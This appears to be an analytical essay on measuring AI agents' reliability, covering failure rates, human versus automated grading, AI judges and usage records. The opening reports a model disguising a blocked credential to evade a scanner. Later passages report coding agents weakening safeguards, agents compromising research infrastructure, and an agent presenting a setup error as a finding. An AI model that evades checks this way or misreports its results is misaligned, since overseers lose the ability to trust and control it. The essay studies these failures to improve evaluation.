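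In another case, a scanner detected an access credential in the model's code and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss what the model was doing.

Longer tasks would increase the risk even if the model were no more likely to misbehave at each step. If each step had a one-in-1,000 chance of an unwanted action, a 20-step test would include at least one about 2% of the time, and a 2,000-step job about 86% of the time. Persistence adds to the risk, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to get round a restriction in a long job than in a short test.

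OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long jobs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

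This is good evidence that the earlier tests missed something important. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the model attempted in those weeks. Without that number, readers can't calculate what failure rate the clean record rules out.

### Waymo's crash rate and the construction closures

Unlike most AI developers, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has enough real-world data to compare its system with human drivers on fairly rare events. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it uses public crash reports and publishes the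 data so others can check them.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them starting 11 November. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

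Waymo had already recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents at closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The department's spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

The 82% figure could not have revealed this weakness. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It also counts only crashes that injured someone, so a car that drives among road workers and happens to miss them does not raise the rate. Waymo says that the construction-zone encounters in November involved no injuries or collisions.

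The three cars' errors were probably not independent either. Human drivers make mistakes for different reasons, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. A closure that confuses one car may confuse every car that follows, so a failure that is rare across all miles can be common at one site.

A regulator that judged Waymo only by the November incidents could take the cars off city streets, where they appear to prevent many injuries. Looking only at the crash rate would leave road workers exposed to a known fault. California's order addressed both concerns by barring the cars from freeways and letting them continue on surface streets. The incidents don't show how dangerous the cars are on freeways overall, because we would also need to know how many road closures they handled correctly.

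### Reporting results by group

The simplest remedy is stratified reporting, or giving a separate score for each type of situation. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average (66.5% and 65.4%). On hotel and travel bookings, however, Opus 5 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.1%. A hotel chain that chose between them on the overall average could easily pick the model that is worse at bookings.

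Separate scores can also reveal a weakness that all models share. In CoworkerBench, agents passed 92.8% of checks that were only technically difficult, but 61.3% of those that required discretion or fairness towards colleagues. Stronger models did better on both kinds of check, but the three strongest configurations still failed 31.4% of the time on the 36 checks about keeping confidences, compared with 8.3% on all other checks.

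Splitting a benchmark into smaller groups of tasks makes each score less precise. A score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points on 50 tasks, compared with 1.8 points on 500. If there are 20 groups and they are independent, there is also a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly from the average by luck alone, at the usual 95% level.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US research institute funded by car insurers, shows that results for small groups can be hard to interpret. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. On Waymo's own page, which covers more miles and counts only injury crashes, the Austin rate is 84% lower. A reader who saw only the first Austin figure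 might worry about a difference that was mostly noise.

### Searching for failures

Testers can get more data on rare situations by creating them deliberately. Suppose a car meets a construction closure on one trip in 10,000, and a company wants to show that it enters a closure on no more than one trip in a million. With random trips, the company would need about three million without a failure. If it instead stages 300 realistic closures and the car handles all of them, the failure rate at closures is at most about 1%. Multiplying that by the one-in-10,000 chance of meeting a closure gives the required limit of one in a million, using 300 trials instead of three million.

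The saving depends on knowing how often closures occur and staging them realistically. It also applies only to situations that someone has thought to test. OpenAI based its new tests on past incidents, so they are best suited to finding similar failures.

Another approach is to search automatically for inputs that make a model fail. This is useful for finding faults to repair, but the number found depends on how hard the tester looked, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

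### Weighting failures by severity

A tester can also give grave failures more weight in the score. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to identify rule violations and assign each a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The result depends heavily on the weights. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation in 1%. These weights count one grave violation the same as four minor ones, which may be reasonable for incorrect refunds but hardly for a deleted database. People who bear the harm may also choose different weights from the company that sells the agent.

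Giving grave failures larger weights brings back the problem of small samples, because an agent's score can then depend heavily on luck. Suppose a minor failure counts as 1 and a grave one as 1,000, and an agent averages 50 minor failures and one grave failure per 1,000 tasks. Its expected total on a 1,000-task test is 1,050. But about 37% of such tests will include no grave failure and give a total near 50, while about 26% will include at least two and give a total above 2,000.

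Rabanser and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by treating safety as a separate requirement that high scores on other measures can't offset. A company could set a maximum rate for grave failures and reject any agent that exceeds it. The company would still need enough trials to show that an agent meets the limit. If the limit were one grave failure in 10,000 tasks, that would take about 30,000 trials without a grave failure.

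## What human reviewers find that automatic grading misses

A limit on serious failures has no effect on those the grader misses. An automatic grader checks only for what its author anticipated, and people who review the same work often find other faults.

### Patches that passed the tests

METR's merge study of March 2026 measured this difference for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for issues in those projects. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

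Such decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores still averaged 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7), so roughly half of the passing patches were not acceptable by this adjusted measure.

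The 68% is an estimate from a small sample, with a standard error of about 6.8 points that METR's confidence intervals don't account for. If the true figure were two standard errors higher or lower, the adjusted score in the example would be about 42% or 62% instead of 50%.

Some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for a project's conventions. But they also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug, faults that tests are supposed to catch. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch succeeded if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so the maintainers' taste mattered less, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

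The maintainers also found differences between models that scored alike on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same number of passing patches (63 and 61), but GPT-5's code was substantially weaker. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. These figures are rough because the benchmark's issues cover a narrow range of lengths.

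Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audits showed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this on 27 issues. On one of them, a patch failed the tests but the maintainer would have accepted it. With so small a sample, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 19%. At that rate, the gap between tests and maintainers would be somewhat smaller than METR estimated.

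METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work and better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The study also provides little evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

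### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on tasks from its own work. Epoch AI explains that in an early version of the test, one researcher counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use in practice. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger round from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

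The graders used a rubric of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean the organisation could safely hand over the task to a model. In a second round, published in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

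GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A buyer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either. But an average over only 11 tasks is imprecise. If Fable's lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of its average lead would be about 7.5 points, and a measured lead of 17 would be compatible with a true lead of about 2 to 32. The rubric also reflects what one employer wants, and a firm with other priorities might get a different gap.

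On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the report contained a finding, but only someone who understood the experiment could see that the finding resulted from a setup error.

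Hong and colleagues note that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have met the easier items on the rubric. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the work is 65% of the way to automation, since someone still has to find and fix each mistake. Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score then leaves out some of the models' progress.

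### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Most came from professionals on freelance platforms, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three people independently compared the agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decided. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional.

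The team had first tried detailed rubrics, which Epoch AI uses, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. It switched to an overall verdict with a written justification. An overall verdict gives no partial credit, but reviewers can consider faults that a rubric's author didn't foresee.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Human graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A simple program could have detected an empty file or a short video, so human graders mattered most for judging quality.

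The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the first results. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better working conditions probably account for part of the increase. In the round that included Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 or $150. A second agent criticised the work so that the first could revise it. Customers can provide the same conditions, so the gain is still useful in practice.

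The 2.5% score in 2025 showed only that the agents of the time could not yet finish most of the projects to a client's satisfaction, which was not enough to conclude that AI systems fundamentally lacked something the work required. Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare pairs of agents, and newer models generally did better even though almost all of their work still failed.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a time horizon would be meaningless on this benchmark. The agents could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to produce some digital art that takes a person hours.

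### How reliable are the reviewers?

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. This is less impressive than it sounds, because almost all the work was bad. If two graders each passed 2.9% of the projects at random, they would also agree 94.4% of the time:

0.029² + 0.971² ≈ 0.944

At a pass rate of 41%, graders marking at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so the same 94.4% agreement would now be strong evidence of reliability. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. To guard against undeserved passes, they audited every deliverable the graders had passed.

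Comparing two agents was harder. Graders could choose either agent or call a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. They preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases. Most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

Scores can also depend on the reviewer. In METR's study, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect the project's standards, the patches or that person's strictness. With only four reviewers in total, the study can't separate these explanations, even though they reviewed hundreds of patches.

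A reviewer's standards may also drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. A consistency-checking script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level on the scoring scale. This example involves only one reviewer and eight reports, so it doesn't show how common such drift is.

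METR also checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw repeated attempts at the same issue, and found no sign of either. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points stricter to 9 points more lenient with each successive wave of reviews, so METR could have missed substantial drift over several waves. Giving reviewers the work in random order would at least spread any drift across the models.

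Reviewers may judge work differently if they know an AI produced it. METR did not tell its maintainers where each patch came from, but the maintainers might have recognised AI habits or remembered a human patch their project had merged. In the Remote Labor Index, graders compare an "alternative" with the professional's "reference", so they know which one is being tested. This could make them too strict with the agent, or too lenient if a rough attempt impresses them.

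Expert reviewers' ratings also reflect their own preferences. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate research ideas that language models had derived from their papers. The 6,749 who responded favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued an idea's probability of being true over its novelty. Senior social scientists were the most critical. A model tuned to score well with such reviewers could learn to propose safe variations on their existing work.

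Polish can mislead people as well. The Center for AI Safety describes a project that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. Developers can also tailor models to reviewers' tastes, as Meta did when it entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference.

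Reviewers could catch more of these faults if they had more time, but their time is expensive. The Remote Labor Index's pass-or-fail reviews took an average of 11.4 minutes each, while most of the projects took hours to complete. Even at that pace, reviewing each of the 230 projects in the private test set three times takes about 131 hours for a single model. At $50 an hour, that would cost more than $6,500, and a developer who wanted to test a new version every day would need a team of full-time graders.

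### Language models as judges

To save this time, many testers use a language model as the judge. They give it the task, the answer to be marked and marking instructions, often with a correct answer or a rubric. The judge may score a single answer, choose the better of two, or mark each rubric item separately.

HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark based on 525 conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT, marks answers item by item against rubrics written by physicians. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that each answer also loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. An answer of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points. Without a correction like this, a model could collect extra rubric points by mentioning everything that might be relevant. But the correction also penalises an answer that is long because the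 case is complicated.

Testers can measure an AI judge's biases by changing something that should not affect its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They also padded answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Despite these biases, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judges in that study are now old, and their different results on padding suggest that testers should measure each new judge.

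AI judges may also favour their own work. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that uses a model to grade its own output, or to choose which of its drafts to submit, could therefore miss faults that a human reviewer would object to.

The Center for AI Safety compared an automated judge with human graders more directly. Its judge is an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set the agent's pass threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

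| Models | Human graders' pass rate | Automatic judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but it greatly overrated the new ones. The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging the work takes the same computer skills that agents lack when they attempt it. To notice GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The judge would have seemed accurate to anyone who checked it only on the earlier models, so testers need new human-graded samples as models change.

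Model judges also have difficulty choosing good research. Evans found that they agreed only weakly with the scientists, in line with the poor results on TASTE. After training on the scientists' ratings, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did up to 27% better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But a model that learns to predict these ratings will probably also learn the scientists' preference for ideas like their own, so it can become a better substitute for the panel without becoming a better judge of research.

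A model judge is more dependable on narrow questions, such as whether an answer matches a known result or mentions a particular drug interaction. It can also help a developer compare successive versions of a model, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out, but the bias won't cancel if the new version writes longer or more polished answers. The Center for AI Safety cites a smaller gap on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where the automatic grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

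Deciding whether to accept a piece of work requires more accuracy than ranking models does. Even if the Remote Labor Index's automatic judge had approved every GPT-5.5 project that human graders accepted, about 65% of the projects it approved would have been ones they rejected.

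## What records of real use show, and how they mislead

When a researcher at OpenAI hands a task to an AI agent, the company's systems record the request, the agent's work and any help the researcher gave. These records cover far more work than a panel of reviewers could judge, and the tasks are ones somebody needed done. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over and OpenAI chose which results to publish, so neither the tasks nor the published figures are a random sample.

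### Logs, incident reports, surveys and trials

Usage logs measure activity well. In October 2026 the average researcher at OpenAI ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the agents' work was any good, and getting from activity to results takes assumptions. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in code output and used a standard economic formula:

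growth in research output = *M*^β

Here *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, research output grows by a factor of 2.83. METR assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If half of the code were padding, *M* would be 4 and the gain would fall to a factor of 2.

Incident reports show that a failure can happen outside a test. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). One such case refutes the claim that agents never do this. To estimate how often they do it, an analyst would also need the number of tasks and the share of failures that someone noticed.

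Surveys can capture opinions that logs don't record. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. They clearly value the agents, but the trade was hypothetical. METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

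A randomised trial can measure the effect of AI. Researchers randomly allow or forbid AI on each task, so the two sets of tasks should otherwise differ only by chance. The method is slow and expensive, and it requires people willing to work without AI.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI described its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded when it could find evidence of the outcome, and tasks with uncertain outcomes did not count. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method to compare March with October.

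The first two rows below give the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported by EconoTimes. The other two come from fitting a curve like METR's through each month's two results, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
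| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but that estimate is much less certain because the horizon is far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate it.

Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. A change in the mix of these tasks can change the average success rate even if agents don't improve. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks and serving code the rest, the average would be about 30%. If researchers learned what agents do well and raised the share of monitoring to 40%, the average would rise to about 47%.

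OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure ability alone. According to the September report, researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time. If the work within each time band also became harder, the published rise would understate the agents' improvement.

Success without help is also a demanding standard. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction during such a task may still save its user hours.

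### Are the benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can handle in practice. The paper draws on OpenAI's data and similar figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, Naam finds that the horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

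The post also estimates that the most capable models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 12 minutes is reasonably close to the 16 minutes in the table above, given how rough that calculation is.

If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, the matching benchmark horizons are 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's. Both are plausible. 50% horizons are typically four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to roughly 33 hours at 50%, a little less than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The arithmetic behind the ratio of 33 seems sound, but the comparison has several problems.

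Naam's benchmark horizons are conversions from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not direct results from METR's tests. As of May, METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so the 26.7-hour figure relies on a relationship that METR could not check at the time. The larger ratios also compare OpenAI's and Google's records with a stronger model than the ratios of 33 and 41 do, since its horizon of 26.7 hours is about four times the 6.6 hours behind the smaller ratios.

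OpenAI and METR may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to a project, and in one comparison contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, the same task could count as one hour in OpenAI's records and ten in METR's.

Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible, for example because the data didn't exist or the agent lacked permission to use it. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a share *q* of tasks is impossible, METR's curve becomes:

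probability of success = (1 − *q*) × σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

The table uses the typical slope of β = 0.86 to show how much shorter the measured horizon would be for an agent whose ability on feasible tasks was unchanged.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 33 |

If 19% of work tasks were impossible, an agent that did exactly as well on the rest as on the benchmark would produce Naam's entire 33-fold gap. If 20% were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% success at any task length. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes may have removed some impossible tasks, but even a modest remaining share could badly distort an 80% horizon.

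A comparison at 50% success is much less sensitive to this problem. The benchmark figure is about 33 hours and OpenAI's internal figure is about 2.2 hours, a ratio of 15. Impossible tasks would explain only a small part of that gap. Differences in human familiarity could explain most or all of it, if METR's contractors are a fair guide.

The ratio also exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so most of the difference in difficulty between a 12-minute horizon and a 6.6-hour one lies above 30 minutes. 6.6 hours is only about 13 times 30 minutes.

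Some of the biases make agents look better in the field. Researchers presumably avoid giving agents tasks that seem hopeless, so success on a random sample of research work would probably be lower than OpenAI's figures. Naam is also right that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear test of success. Whatever the cause of the gap, the internal horizon is a better guide than the benchmark one for someone who needs an 80% chance that an agent will finish the work it is given.

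Naam lists three objections from critics: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks may be impossible. The post uses little or no Anthropic data, so a large lead at Anthropic could help explain why the 1 September estimate is so much higher than those for OpenAI's and Google's models. It would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a company's records with an estimate for that company's own models.

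Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The calculation from OpenAI's two time bands also shows slow growth at 80%, over a slightly longer period. At 50%, however, a doubling time of five months is not much longer than the 3.6 months reported for METR's benchmark. The internal records are better evidence that reliability is lagging than that progress in general is slow.

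### Faster research at Anthropic

METR reached a very different conclusion about the pace of progress when it examined Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

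METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without that assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

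The 1.9 figure measures research only indirectly, through how fast benchmark results improved, so it would also rise if Anthropic had put more of its effort into the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. It also depends on which data are included and how they are analysed. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

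METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend, but they must rely on METR's judgment for much of the case that AI caused it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

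One rival explanation is a change in training. After the assessment appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

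METR's account allows for part of this, since Lorica reports that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. A one-off improvement in training should produce a faster but steady rate, whereas better AI assistance should make the rate keep rising as the assistants improve. A few more months of results might help distinguish the two explanations.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's November data also count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at one company, its effects should be visible at the other. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as in July, and code per person rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

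That is a fair warning against treating code as research, but a flat number of experiments is weak evidence too. Experiments need computing power, which agents can't supply by writing more code. OpenAI also restricted its training systems in July and August, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A researcher who ran the same number of experiments might also have chosen them better or learned more from each.

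### Developers who thought AI made them faster

The most reliable way to find out whether AI speeds people up is to randomly assign when they can use it. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, so a survey alone would have wrongly shown a speedup.

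The result applies to developers who knew their projects well, which left less for an assistant to contribute, and who used models from early 2025. The estimates for individuals were very imprecise because each developer averaged only about 15 tasks. One of them, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, gives a personal range from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. This participant questioned how widely others were applying the finding more than the finding itself.

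METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but encountered selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those it is meant to represent. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 50% of their time and the other half 10%. The average saving is 30%, but if the first group stays away, the trial will measure 10%.

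Random assignment can't correct for who chooses to join a study, because it happens only after people have agreed to take part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some participants kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part.

Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. Suppose a developer starts three tasks together and finishes them all two hours later. Each took two hours by the clock, as it might have without AI, but the developer completed three tasks in that time instead of one.

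METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the repeat study doesn't provide a reliable number to replace it.

### What the records leave out

Logs cover everyone who uses a product, but that group changes over time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If Codex's average success rate had fallen, the reason might have been that less experienced people were giving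 it harder tasks. Following the same users on similar kinds of task over time would remove part of this problem.

For many tasks, the log doesn't show whether the result was right. Suppose a classifier can label only 600 of 1,000 tasks as successes or failures, and labels 46% of those as successes. The success rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 28%, if every unlabeled task failed, to about 68%, if every one succeeded. The unlabeled tasks probably differ from the labeled ones, because a program that runs leaves clearer evidence of success than a piece of advice does. Measurability bias can therefore affect records of real use even when people use an agent for every kind of work.

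The classifier may also become more generous as models improve, like the automated judge that matched human graders on older agents but overrated newer ones. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but the ratings came partly from Claude itself. Claude counted as leading a task only if it completed most of it from a broad request under human supervision, so the 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates either. A company can check such ratings by having people who know the work review a random sample of sessions, including ones the classifier couldn't settle.

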